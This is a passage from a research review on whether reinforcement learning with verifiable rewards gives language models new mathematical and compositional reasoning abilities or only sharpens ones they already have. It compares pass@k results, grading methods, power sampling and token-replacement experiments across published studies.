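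Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check each step of such solutions from instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, looking for skipped steps, faulty logic, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts. Right answers with flawed reasoning turned up for every model and benchmark, and drawing more samples didn't reduce the problem. These false positives inflated pass@k more than the paper's other measures. This makes sense because a single lucky solution is enough for a pass, whereas a vote requires the same answer to come up repeatedly.

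How much this matters for the crossing curves depends on whether the base model used valid reasoning in its rare successes. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that a model had solved on fewer than 5% of tries. The table shows how many of these problems had at least one solution with valid reasoning.

| Problems | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
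| AIME 2024, guessable questions removed | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Visual mathematics | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

(They set aside a seventh AIME problem that the base model had solved, because its solution skipped steps.)

*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reports a similar impression from a random sample of outputs, in which most correct answers rested on valid reasoning. However, correct answers in a random sample come mainly from problems that a model solves often, while the crossing depends on problems it solves rarely. Yue and colleagues' check is therefore more relevant, but it covers only a few problems on AIME.

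Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They proposed CoT-Pass@K, a version of pass@k that counts a sample as correct only if both the answer and the written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), are right. They applied it to Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, the version trained with RLVR, at up to 1,024 samples per problem.

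The base model caught up with the trained one on ordinary pass@k, as in the earlier study. Under CoT-Pass@K, however, the trained model stayed clearly ahead at every k on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because the contest took place after the base model's training data ended. The trained model's advantage was less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, because the base model already found sound solutions within a few tries, and it had no advantage on Minerva. The evidence that training added reasoning ability therefore comes from only 60 problems and one pair of models.

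Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only answers could improve reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does, it earns a higher average reward, and GRPO makes it more frequent. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions are sound and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest are flawed and do so 10% of the time. In a large group, GRPO then gives sound solutions an average score of about +1.5 and flawed ones about −0.4. But a flawed solution that reaches the right answer gets the same positive score as a sound one that does. After 180 steps of their training run, many correct answers to the easier questions still came with flawed reasoning.

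The argument is compatible with sharpening, because it assumes a base model that already produces some sound solutions. If the trained model still led the base model at 1,024 samples, that would be evidence that training does more than sharpen.

### Can an automated grader check the reasoning?

There were too many solutions to read by hand, so Wen and colleagues graded them with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They ran it three times on each solution and reported results under three rules, which accept a solution if it was graded sound at least once, in a majority of runs, or in all three. They also checked the grades by hand on some of the hardest problems.

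Wang and colleagues compared several models with human checkers and found that even GPT-4o was poor at spotting flawed solutions that reach the right answer. According to *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), reasoning models used as graders without further training sometimes try to solve the problem themselves instead of checking the solution, or get stuck in loops.

Three readings help less than they appear to. Wen and colleagues calculate that errors shrink exponentially with the number of readings, but this assumes that the errors are independent, and a model that overlooks a subtle flaw once will probably overlook it again. They also report that at least one of the three rules gave the right verdict in every difficult case they studied. This is bound to be true whenever the readings disagree, because the most lenient rule accepts the solution and the strictest rejects it.

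Grading errors could favor either model. If the base model reaches the right answer by flawed reasoning in 50 of its 1,024 samples, a grader that wrongly accepts just 1% of such solutions has about a 40% chance of passing at least one. This would overstate the base model's ability and make the trained model's lead more impressive. But the grader's instructions also list missing steps as an error. If the base model writes briefer solutions, the grader may reject sound ones as incomplete, and the trained model's lead would partly reflect how fully it writes out its work. Having people grade a random sample of solutions from both models, without knowing which model wrote each one, would show how large each error is.

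### Requiring a minimum success rate

Dragoi and colleagues deal with luck differently, using a measure called Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves on at least a fraction τ of its tries. For example, Cover@0.2 is the share of problems with a success rate of at least 20%. They cite a similar earlier measure, G-Pass@k, which is mostly about success rates above 50%.

They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with weights

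k × (1 − τ)^(k−1)

At k = 1, all thresholds count equally, and the average is pass@1. As k grows, the weight moves towards very low thresholds. At k = 1,024, 95% of the weight is on thresholds below a 0.3% success rate. Pass@1,024 is therefore almost the same for a model that solves a problem on 1% of tries as for one that solves it every time.

The trained models' advantage grows when a problem must be solved more often to count as solved. On five kinds of generated math problems that differed from the training problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a 20% success rate on 14.9% of problems, and GRPO raised this to 22.7%. At an 80% success rate, the share rose from 1.1% to 12.0%. The ranking of training methods can also depend on the threshold. On a set of integration problems, GRPO reached the 20% threshold on 66.0% of problems, compared with 60.0% for PPO, but it reached the 80% threshold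 on only 48.7%, compared with 55.7% for PPO.

These results can't settle whether the base model had the ability, because a latent ability by definition appears rarely. A 20% threshold excludes nearly everything that elicitation is supposed to bring out, so Cover@0.2 should rise whether training uncovered old solutions or created new ones. A better threshold would be just high enough to exclude guessing. It would depend on the benchmark, since a blind guess is right 0.1% of the time on AIME and 25% of the time on a four-option question. Even then, the measure would not detect flawed reasoning.

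### One success in a thousand, or none

Suppose that in 1,000 samples, a base model produces a correct solution once and one particular wrong answer 300 times. A majority vote picks the wrong answer, and sharpening the answer distribution with α = 4 increases the ratio between the two from 300 to about 8 billion. A checker could identify the correct solution, given about 1,000 samples for every such problem. Training with a checker could avoid the need for so many samples on each new question, but a GRPO group of eight would contain the solution less than 1% of the time.

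Rare successes may not be good training material. In *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, Liu, Qian and Chen (2026) fine-tuned instruction-tuned models on questions from two sets of multiple-choice logic problems, choosing those that a model had failed under greedy decoding but solved within eight samples. The benefit came from questions solved in the first few samples, while those that took more samples added no net gain. Many of the late successes were probably guesses, which would teach the model little.

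When every sample fails, the base model may still be able to solve the problem. By the earlier rule of three, even zero successes in 10,000 tries are consistent with a success rate of up to 0.03%. Liu and colleagues therefore describe unsolved questions as missed by the search and don't conclude that the model can't answer them. Their fine-tuned models answered some test questions that the original model missed in eight samples, though it might have answered those too with more samples.

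## Can training reach problems the base model never solves?

Because a checker can reward correct answers that a model rarely gives, RLVR should be more likely than label-free training to teach it to solve new problems. Yue and colleagues saw little sign of this, and the share of problems their model solved within 256 tries fell as training went on. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) cites *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) for the opposite view, that prolonged reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. Longer training evidently doesn't always have the same effect, so other experiments have tried to control what a model has learned beforehand and which problems it trains on.

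### How small improvements multiply

Many problems require a chain of correct steps. If a model gets each of ten steps right 60% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes the whole chain about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). If training raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it completes the chain about 60% of the time. Training can therefore make the model solve a problem about a hundred times as often without teaching it a new kind of step.

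| Steps in the chain | Success at 60% per step | Chance of at least one success in 1,024 tries | Success at 95% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | 100% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 99.8% | 60% |
| 20 | 0.004% | 3.7% | 36% |

(The third column is for 60% per step.)

The base model would almost certainly solve a ten-step problem within 1,024 tries, so the ability counts as latent. It would probably fail every try at a twenty-step problem, so the same improvement would count as a new capability. That label fairly describes what the model can do in practice, but it is more accurate to say that the model learned to carry out each step more reliably.

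Sharpening could produce the same jump without being given any correct answers. Suppose that at each of the twenty steps the model makes the right choice 60% of the time and one particular wrong choice 40% of the time. Sharpening with α = 4 raises the probability of the right choice to 84%, and the chain's success rate rises from 0.004% to 2.7%, or one try in 37. Going from no successes in 1,024 tries to regular success therefore does not prove that training did more than sharpen. The outside reward matters most at steps where the model's usual choice is wrong, because sharpening makes that wrong choice more likely.

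In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang and colleagues tested this arithmetic on six models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, most of them instruction-tuned. They used GRPO to train the models on 12,800 problems, each requiring one operation in one of four invented algebraic systems. One system is ordinary addition with numbers written in base 7, using letters as digits. For example, "FWD (ad) + BACK (ef)" means 3 − 33, and the answer is "BACK (ec)", or −30. The 800 test problems each chained two to five operations.

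The product of a model's success rates on the separate steps predicted its success on the whole problem well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Of the problems a model had failed in all 128 tries before training, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least 12.5% afterwards, and the average success rate on these improved problems was 60%. Wang and colleagues call this a new capability, although they say it comes from amplifying existing skills.

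Some of these abilities were probably latent rather than new, since 128 tries can easily miss a rare solution. In the paper's illustration, a model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time, compared with about 17% if it gets each step right 70% of the time. At the lower rate, a model would usually fail all 128 tries but succeed at least once in 1,024.

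The models may also have needed to learn how to present their answers, which is simpler than learning algebra. Their average reward started near zero and rose sharply within 100 training steps, and the scoring accepted only an exact match in a marked box. If a model was initially presenting its answers wrongly, correcting the format would raise its score on every problem it could already solve. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had already mastered.

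### Learning to combine known skills

A model that performs each step reliably will still fail if it doesn't chain the steps together. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated these two abilities using 25 functions that alter a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels or repeating each character. They gave the functions meaningless names such as func_16. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned what each function did by fine-tuning on about 116,000 correct solutions to single-function problems. After that, the prompts gave only the functions' names.

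In the next stage, the researchers trained the model on some of the functions and tested it on combinations of the others. They compared reinforcement learning with rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model only on its own correct solutions.

| Training in the next stage | Accuracy on two nested functions | Accuracy on three |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
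| Rejection fine-tuning, two nested functions | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, two nested functions | 64% | 27% |

Compounding errors on single functions can't explain the low accuracy in the first row. That model was about 90% accurate on single functions, so independent errors would give about 81% on two nested functions and 73% on three. When Yuan and colleagues had another language model sort the errors on three nested functions, more than half of this model's responses ignored the nesting completely. After reinforcement learning on nested pairs, none did, and most of the remaining errors came from applying a single function wrongly.

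The pass@k curves also differed from those in the previous section. On problems with five nested functions, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 points with one try to about 25 points with 1,024 tries. On problems with one or two functions, which the starting model could already solve given enough tries, the lead shrank as the number of tries increased. Yuan and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks hide new skills because they contain many of these easier problems.

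The skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target (95 − 14 + 18 = 99). A model that knew the basics of Countdown solved 17% of three-number puzzles. After reinforcement learning on nested string functions alone, it solved 35%. A model with the same string training but no Countdown basics failed completely.

This is the best evidence here that training can do more than make individual steps more reliable, but the model had first been fine-tuned on 116,000 single-function solutions, which may have taught it to treat every problem as a single function. The original instruction-tuned model had presumably been trained on a lot of code, including nested functions, so reinforcement learning could have restored an ability that the fine-tuning had suppressed. Testing how well the model chains functions when given their definitions, before and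 after the fine-tuning, would help show whether reinforcement learning taught the ability or restored it.

Other studies found it harder to teach models to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each, but rarely solved problems that needed both. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings when a problem required a new strategy. Yuan and colleagues reply that training on separate skills gave the models no reason to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, while practice on the separate skills helped less with combined tasks.

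*Select and Improve* (2026) presents a more direct conflict. Its models had to solve chains of algebra problems in which each problem used the previous answer. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems helped a great deal if earlier fine-tuning had included two-problem chains, and not at all if it hadn't, even though the model could solve each problem on its own. The results may differ because training began with chains of different lengths. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, which their model sometimes solved by chance. A model that has never chained problems may almost never complete a chain of three to five, so it would earn almost no reward to learn from.

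*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) reports a similarly negative result for models of up to 32 billion parameters writing small programs. Reinforcement learning preserved the depth of composition that the models had gained from fine-tuning but did not increase it. By contrast, *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports that models trained on Countdown solved puzzles with more numbers and with arrangements of operations absent from training, although one kind of lopsided arrangement remained difficult.

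### Shortcuts that no one demonstrated

Nobody can be sure what a pretrained language model's training text contained. Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this problem by pretraining a small network on an artificial language of 20 letters. Each rule of the language pairs a letter with a string and allows either to replace the other. For example, if ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, the word bae contracts first to bc and then to a. The pretraining data contained only single rule applications, in long random sequences.

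In the next stage, the network had to contract a word to a single target letter within 256 tokens. It earned a reward if its output was well formed and ended in the right letter, whatever rules it used. For the harder words, even the shortest solution that applied one rule at a time would exceed the token limit, so the network had to merge steps, for example by going straight from bae to a.

Before reinforcement learning, the network solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 tries each. Afterward, it solved problems at both levels within 16 tries. Because the researchers knew every rule, they could check whether each merged step was valid. Valid merged steps began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and became more common than single steps only at about 12,500. A shorter run would have missed much of this change, which supports prolonged training.

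Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first and then levelled off. It also produced many shortcuts, but most were invalid. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference with a simple comparison. In a group of G answers with n successes, suppose a shortcut appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. GRPO then changes its probability in proportion to

k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

Suppose four of eight answers succeed, and a bad shortcut appears in one success and three failures. The shortcut's rate among successes minus its rate among failures is ¼ − ¾ = −½, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model to copy the successful answers in full, including the one with the bad shortcut.

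The pretraining data still mattered. Valid shortcuts appeared reliably only when the pretraining text contained runs of consecutive contractions. A control text with about as many contractions, but more scattered, did not reliably produce them. The paper concludes that the base model supplies weak components and that reinforcement learning combines them into procedures.

A repeat of the experiment used Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logic circuits after learning to remove one gate at a time. The starting model solved 39 of 40 circuits when the one-gate method fitted within the token limit, but rarely solved larger ones even in 1,024 tries. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four increasingly difficult levels, with up to 16 tries per circuit. All of these solutions used a valid merged step. Nine circuits needed a merged step that training had never required, and the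 model applied it correctly in seven of them.

In these experiments, the model learned to assemble procedures that it hardly ever wrote before training. But the problems were unsolvable because of the token limit. With more tokens, the starting model could probably have solved many of the circuits one gate at a time. Training therefore taught it a much shorter way to do a task it could probably already do.

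### When every attempt fails

As noted earlier, GRPO needs both successes and failures in a group to learn from a problem's rewards. If the success rate is p, the chance of such a group is

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

which is close to G × p when p is small. For the twenty-step chain at 60% per step, only about one group of eight in 3,400 would give the model anything to learn from. If p is exactly zero, no number of groups will. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models, records a run on a task far beyond the model's ability in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps.

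This limit applies to training on a problem alone at the model's current success rate, which training on easier problems can raise. If practice on short chains lifted each step from 60% to 80%, the twenty-step chain would succeed 1.2% of the time, and one group in eleven would be useful. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, showed this effect on a task of finding paths through a graph. They tried methods that reward partial progress, encourage varied answers or assign credit to particular steps, but none helped a model that never found a correct path. Adding easier graphs to the training set helped without any change to the algorithm.

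Partial credit can work on other tasks. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes programming problems that a model never solved in the attempts allowed. The researchers first rewarded the model for each test its program passed, then switched to rewarding only programs that passed them all. The rate of full passes stayed below 1% for about another 450 steps and then jumped. The results may differ from Prakash and Buvanesh's because the tasks differ. A program that passes half its tests is often halfway to a solution, while a path that comes close to the goal may be a dead end.

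A stronger model can also supply what the weaker one lacks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* combines a little of this help with reinforcement learning in three rounds. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw 256 answers to each training problem, repeat this with different random seeds, and sort the problems by how many tries the first success took.
2. Pick 20 to 43 problems near the limit of what the model can solve, some just inside it and some just outside, and fine-tune the model on a teacher's worked solutions to them.
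3. Run GRPO on a range of problems hard enough to stretch the model but easy enough to produce some successes.

The researchers applied this to five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on MATH-500 and two years of AIME. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Across the five models, there were 538 cases where a starting model failed a test problem in all 256 tries. The curriculum models solved 226 of these and failed 38 that the starting models had solved. Luck alone would produce about as many losses as gains, so the improvement is real under these test conditions.

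However, those conditions are questionable. The paper reports that Qwen3-8B had a single-try accuracy of 20.3% on MATH-500 before training, but Arzhantsev and colleagues measured 84.5% for a model of that name. The paper also reports a single-try score of 0% on AIME 2024 for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model built for long reasoning. Truncated or badly formatted answers could explain such scores, and training may partly have fixed those problems. The paper also gives two different single-try scores, 63.9% and 46.1%, for the same trained version of Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500.

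The main comparisons also do not include a model trained only on the teacher's solutions, so the contribution of reinforcement learning is unclear. Those solutions brought in information from outside the model, as distillation does. The experiment suggests that a few dozen examples can help a lot when they are at the limit of a model's ability, but it does not suggest that reward alone extended that limit.

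### Agents that use tools

A model that can search for documents may need to search several times, because what it looks for next depends on what it has just found. More attempts don't help much if each attempt ends too early. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds when each may use a tool up to T times. At T = 0, this is ordinary pass@k.

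One study trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions from HotPotQA, each of which draws on two encyclopedia paragraphs. One copy learned by GRPO and the other by imitating worked examples. The models could search ten paragraphs per question. Comparison questions name both things to look up, while bridge questions, such as one asking the nationality of a film's director, require the answer to one search before the next. As a control, the models also attempted mathematics problems without any tool, and neither copy trained on these. The table shows how many of 100 problems of each kind the models solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches per attempt where the tool was available.

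| Problems | Starting model | Imitation | GRPO | Gained by GRPO | Lost by GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

The GRPO model scored slightly lower than the starting model on bridge questions when given a single attempt, at 33.5% against 36.3%. It overtook the starting model at about four attempts, and its lead was largest at 64. Zhai and colleagues interpret this as an expansion of what the model can do, because a gain in reliability alone would be largest at one attempt and shrink with more attempts.

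Four extra problems out of 100 are weak support for that claim. They reflect five gains and one loss, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. The imitation model gained five mathematics problems without training on any mathematics, which gives an idea of how much these counts vary. A GRPO checkpoint saved 150 steps before the end of training solved only 78 bridge questions. The evidence for a difference between GRPO and imitation is stronger. GRPO solved nine bridge questions that the imitation model missed, while the imitation model solved only one that GRPO missed. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time.

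As T varied, the starting model solved 3 of the 100 bridge questions without searching, 67 with one search, 76 with two and 77 with five, so most of these questions evidently don't need a chain of searches. The GRPO model's results levelled off at the same number of searches but a few points higher, so it had not learned to search for longer. Any gain seems to have come from making better use of what it found.

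Zhai and colleagues describe the mechanism as reweighting, in which training favors strategies that the starting model already used occasionally. The starting model assigned high probability to the trained model's search queries and somewhat lower probability to its reasoning. Reweighting is hard to reconcile with their formal definition of expansion, which requires a problem that the starting model could not solve with unlimited attempts. It can't make such a problem solvable, but it can make a rare strategy common enough to appear within 64 attempts. On mathematics, they found neither expansion nor any other clear effect.

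### What small models can't settle

Nearly all of these experiments used models with 12 billion parameters or fewer, and the clearest results come from invented tasks. With invented tasks, researchers know what a model has already learned, but the problems are also easy to divide into known steps. Proofs and large programs are usually harder to divide this way, a limitation that Yuan and colleagues acknowledge in their work.

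The answer could differ in either direction for larger models. They have more skills that training could combine, and they succeed more often by chance, so fewer problems would give no reward. They have also been trained on more worked solutions, which makes it harder to tell whether a combination is new to them.

Some frontier systems now solve problems that no one had solved before. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. No training text could have contained the finished proof. But the result doesn't show which stage supplied the ability, since pretraining, reinforcement learning and a long search while solving the problem could all have contributed. Separating their effects would require testing the base model with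 the same tools and the same amount of computation.

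## How much of the gain from reinforcement learning can sharpening reproduce?

RLVR usually raises a model's accuracy on a single try, whether or not it teaches the model to solve new problems. Karan and Du's results suggested that sharpening could achieve most of that gain without using correct answers. Two studies test this more directly. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) trains the same models with one algorithm, rewarding either correct answers or outputs that are likely under the original model. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of RLVR's gain a base model recovers with a different sampling method. In both studies, power sampling helped on MATH-500 but not on harder competition problems.

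### One algorithm, four objectives

Mittal and colleagues start from the reinforcement learning objective described earlier, a reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model p. They vary the reward and measure drift from the power distribution p^α instead of p.

| Objective | Reward | Penalty for drifting from | Best possible model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | correct answers | – | always answers correctly |
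| Tilted sampling | correct answers | p^α | proportional to p^α × exp(r/β) |
| Distribution sharpening | log p(x) | – | always writes the most probable text |
| Tempered sampling | none | p^α | the power distribution |

Tilted sampling connects the others. A small β makes correctness dominate, and an infinite β leaves only the power distribution.

Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct were trained on MATH questions, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on a harder set called DeepScaleR. All three are instruction-tuned, so the results are only indirect evidence about base models. The table shows single-try accuracy in percent. Beam search also looks for probable outputs, by extending the four most probable partial texts in parallel. HMMT is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament.

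| Method | Qwen 3B, MATH-500 | Llama 3B, MATH-500 | Qwen 4B, AIME 2024 | Qwen 4B, AIME 2025 | Qwen 4B, HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 58.3 | 38.2 | 29.5 | 27.6 | 9.4 |
| Power sampling, α = 4 | 65.8 | 46.3 | 27.6 | 24.4 | 6.9 |
| Beam search | 69.2 | 44.8 | 30.0 | 26.7 | 6.7 |
| Distribution sharpening, last checkpoint | 19.6 | 1.9 | 12.0 | 19.9 | 4.9 |
| Distribution sharpening, best checkpoint | 63.5 | 40.9 | 35.4 | 28.5 | 13.6 |
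| Tempered sampling, α = 1.25, last checkpoint | 61.7 | 38.5 | 35.2 | 28.3 | 15.3 |
| Task reward, last checkpoint | 66.9 | 51.5 | 40.9 | 32.2 | 16.6 |

On MATH-500, power sampling reproduced 87% of the gain from task-reward training for Qwen and 61% for Llama. On Minerva, it did slightly better than task-reward training with both models. On the competition problems, it scored 2 to 3 points below ordinary sampling, while task-reward training gained 5 to 11 points.

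Sharpening may not have caused that shortfall. At α = 1 the power distribution is just the original model, so the sampler should match ordinary sampling. Instead it scored 22.4%, 16.0% and 5.5% on the three competitions, which is 4 to 12 points too low, so something else in the set-up was apparently lowering accuracy. Raising α from 1 to 4 improved all three scores, but even without this problem the gains would not have been enough to match task-reward training on AIME 2024 or HMMT.

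Mild sharpening did better when Mittal and colleagues trained it into the model. At α = 1.25, tempered sampling produced half as much gain as the task reward on AIME 2024 and about four fifths as much on HMMT, without using any correct answers in training. This is a better result for sharpening than the paper's conclusion suggests. But the gain on AIME 2025 was under a point, and at α = 2 the last checkpoint scored below the original model on all three competitions. A user would need some correct answers to choose α, or to pick the best checkpoint from a run that later collapses.

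The collapse comes from the preference for short texts explained earlier. The optimiser was still working, since the likelihood reward kept rising while accuracy fell. To confirm the cause, Mittal and colleagues had the model keep writing up to a fixed length during training and counted the probability of every token, including those after its end marker, so that stopping early no longer raised the reward. With this change, distribution sharpening scored 60.0% on MATH-500 with Qwen at the last checkpoint, compared with 19.6% before, and 44.5% with Llama, compared with 1.9%. Task-reward training under the same rule reached 65.8% and 50.6%. Length therefore explains the collapse but not the whole gap between the two rewards.

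### Power sampling on AIME

Zhang and colleagues study an actual base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and a version they trained with GRPO on DAPO-17k after removing problems that duplicated ones from AIME 2022 or 2023. Their main test is the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with responses of up to 8,192 tokens. Training raised single-try accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The table gives single-try accuracy in percent for this pair of models and two others. The next section explains the token-replacement column.

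| Benchmark | Starting model | Greedy | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | Token replacement | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.8 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 85.3 | 84.4 |
| | Qwen3-8B-Base | 74.6 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 46.8 | 46.2 | 49.7 | 57.5 | 59.3 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B-Base | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| | Qwen3-8B-Base | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 27.1 | 26.7 |
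| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Base | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 21.0 | 22.9 |
| | Qwen3-8B-Base | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 25.4 | 26.3 |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the RLVR gain in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, compared with 87% in Karan and Du's results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Part of the difference arises because Zhang and colleagues draw their baseline samples at a temperature of 0.6, which already sharpens the distribution for each token. If we measure Karan and Du's gains from their low-temperature score instead, the 87% falls to 61%. Zhang and colleagues also used different models and their own RLVR training, so the remaining difference has no single explanation.

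The MATH-500 gain came mostly from solving the same problems more reliably. Over eight tries per problem, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 408 of the 500 problems at least once with ordinary sampling and 400 with power sampling. It solved ten problems only with ordinary sampling and two only with power sampling.

Over all 120 AIME problems, the 4B model scored about 10% with ordinary sampling, 11% with power sampling and 12% with greedy decoding. Power sampling also left more responses without a final answer (22.4%, up from 12.2%) and made more end in repetition (13.1%, up from 6.7%). If every unfinished response had reached an answer and been right as often as the finished ones, power sampling would have scored about 14%, which is still a smaller gain than RLVR's.

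A better sampler might still reproduce more of the gain. Zhang and colleagues kept the original 16 blocks and ten steps per block but allowed much longer texts, so each step covered more tokens. Their results don't establish how well exact samples from the power distribution would do on long solutions.

### Replacing 4% of the tokens

Token replacement is a way to test which token positions account for the gain from RLVR. At each position, the program compares the base model's most probable next token with the trained model's, given the same preceding text. It uses the trained model's token if the two differ and otherwise samples from the base model as usual. On the AIME problems, the tokens differed at about 4% of positions, and using the trained model's tokens there raised accuracy to 18.4%, which recovers 90.5% of the gain (95% interval 77% to 109%).

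*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, reports the same pattern for Qwen2.5-32B and two trained versions of it. On AIME 2024, using about 38 tokens per response (4%) from the weaker trained model raised the base model's accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the trained model's level. In the reverse experiment, putting about 29 base-model tokens into the trained model's responses lowered its accuracy to 8%. Raising the base model to the stronger trained model's 44% took about 280 tokens per response.

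The base model may do less than 96% of the reasoning even though it writes about 96% of the tokens, because each replacement becomes part of the text it continues and can redirect everything after it. Responses with token replacement averaged 6,217 tokens, about 250 of them replaced, compared with 6,504 tokens for the trained model and 3,248 for the base model. Ten yes-or-no choices are enough to specify an AIME answer, which is one of 1,000 numbers, so 250 replacements could in principle supply much of the solution. In 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, about five replacements per response changed a number.

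On one of those problems, the base model could check for a mistake but did not start the check itself. The problem is to count the integer pairs (x, y) between −100 and 100 with 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The expression factors, which gives one family of 51 pairs and another of 67. In one response, right after these were added to get 118, the base model's preferred next token would have opened a new section, but the trained model's token was "Wait". The base model then wrote most of a check for overlap, found that (0, 0) was in both families, and gave the correct answer, 117.

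Three quarters of the replacements in the 38 responses were less informative swaps of ordinary words, such as "perhaps" for "maybe". Zhang and colleagues also tried fixed rules that insert "Wait" or the prefix "Re" where the trained model tends to use them, and accuracy fell to between 2% and 5%. The trained model writes "Wait" nearly six times per response, but the word evidently helps only in the right places.

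Finding exactly where the base and trained models disagree requires running the trained one, but the base model's uncertainty is a good guide. Given one position from the 10% where the two models' predictions differ most and another from the rest, the base model is less certain at the first about 95% of the time. Choosing the token at such positions is harder. When Zhang and colleagues applied power sampling only there, accuracy stayed at 9.8%.

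*Sparse but Critical* finds that, where the base and trained models' predictions differ substantially, the trained model's most likely token is among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time. The base model may still rarely write the whole solution, because it would have to pick the right token at many such positions.

### What 256 tries show

Zhang and colleagues also drew hundreds of samples per AIME problem for the 4B models. The table shows pass@k in percent.

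| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| RLVR | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Token replacement | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |

The base model catches up with the trained one at 256 tries, as in the study by Yue and colleagues. Some of these successes may be lucky guesses, but the result suggests that the base model could already produce many of the solutions that RLVR makes common. Power sampling did not make them common. An ability can therefore be latent in the sense used here even if sharpening cannot bring it out.

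Token replacement kept more of the base model's variety than the trained model did and beat it by 6.1 points at 256 tries (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0). Its lead over the base model could be due to chance. To check whether mixing the two models' responses would do as well, Zhang and colleagues let the trained model write 92% of the responses and the base model the rest. This mixture matched token replacement on a single try but reached only 61.5% at 256. Apparently, the accuracy gain from RLVR can be had with less loss of variety than usual. However, token replacement uses more computation per try because it runs both models at every step.

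### The first word

Every response under token replacement began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. Forcing the base model to start with that word, with no further help, raised accuracy on the AIME problems from 10.0% to 13.2%, or 35% of the RLVR gain. Using the base model's own top token wherever the two models disagreed added another 1.5 points, and using the trained model's tokens there instead added 3.7 more. In 43% of responses, "Alright" replaced "Assistant", so the new opening may partly stop the base model from continuing the chat format instead of solving the problem.

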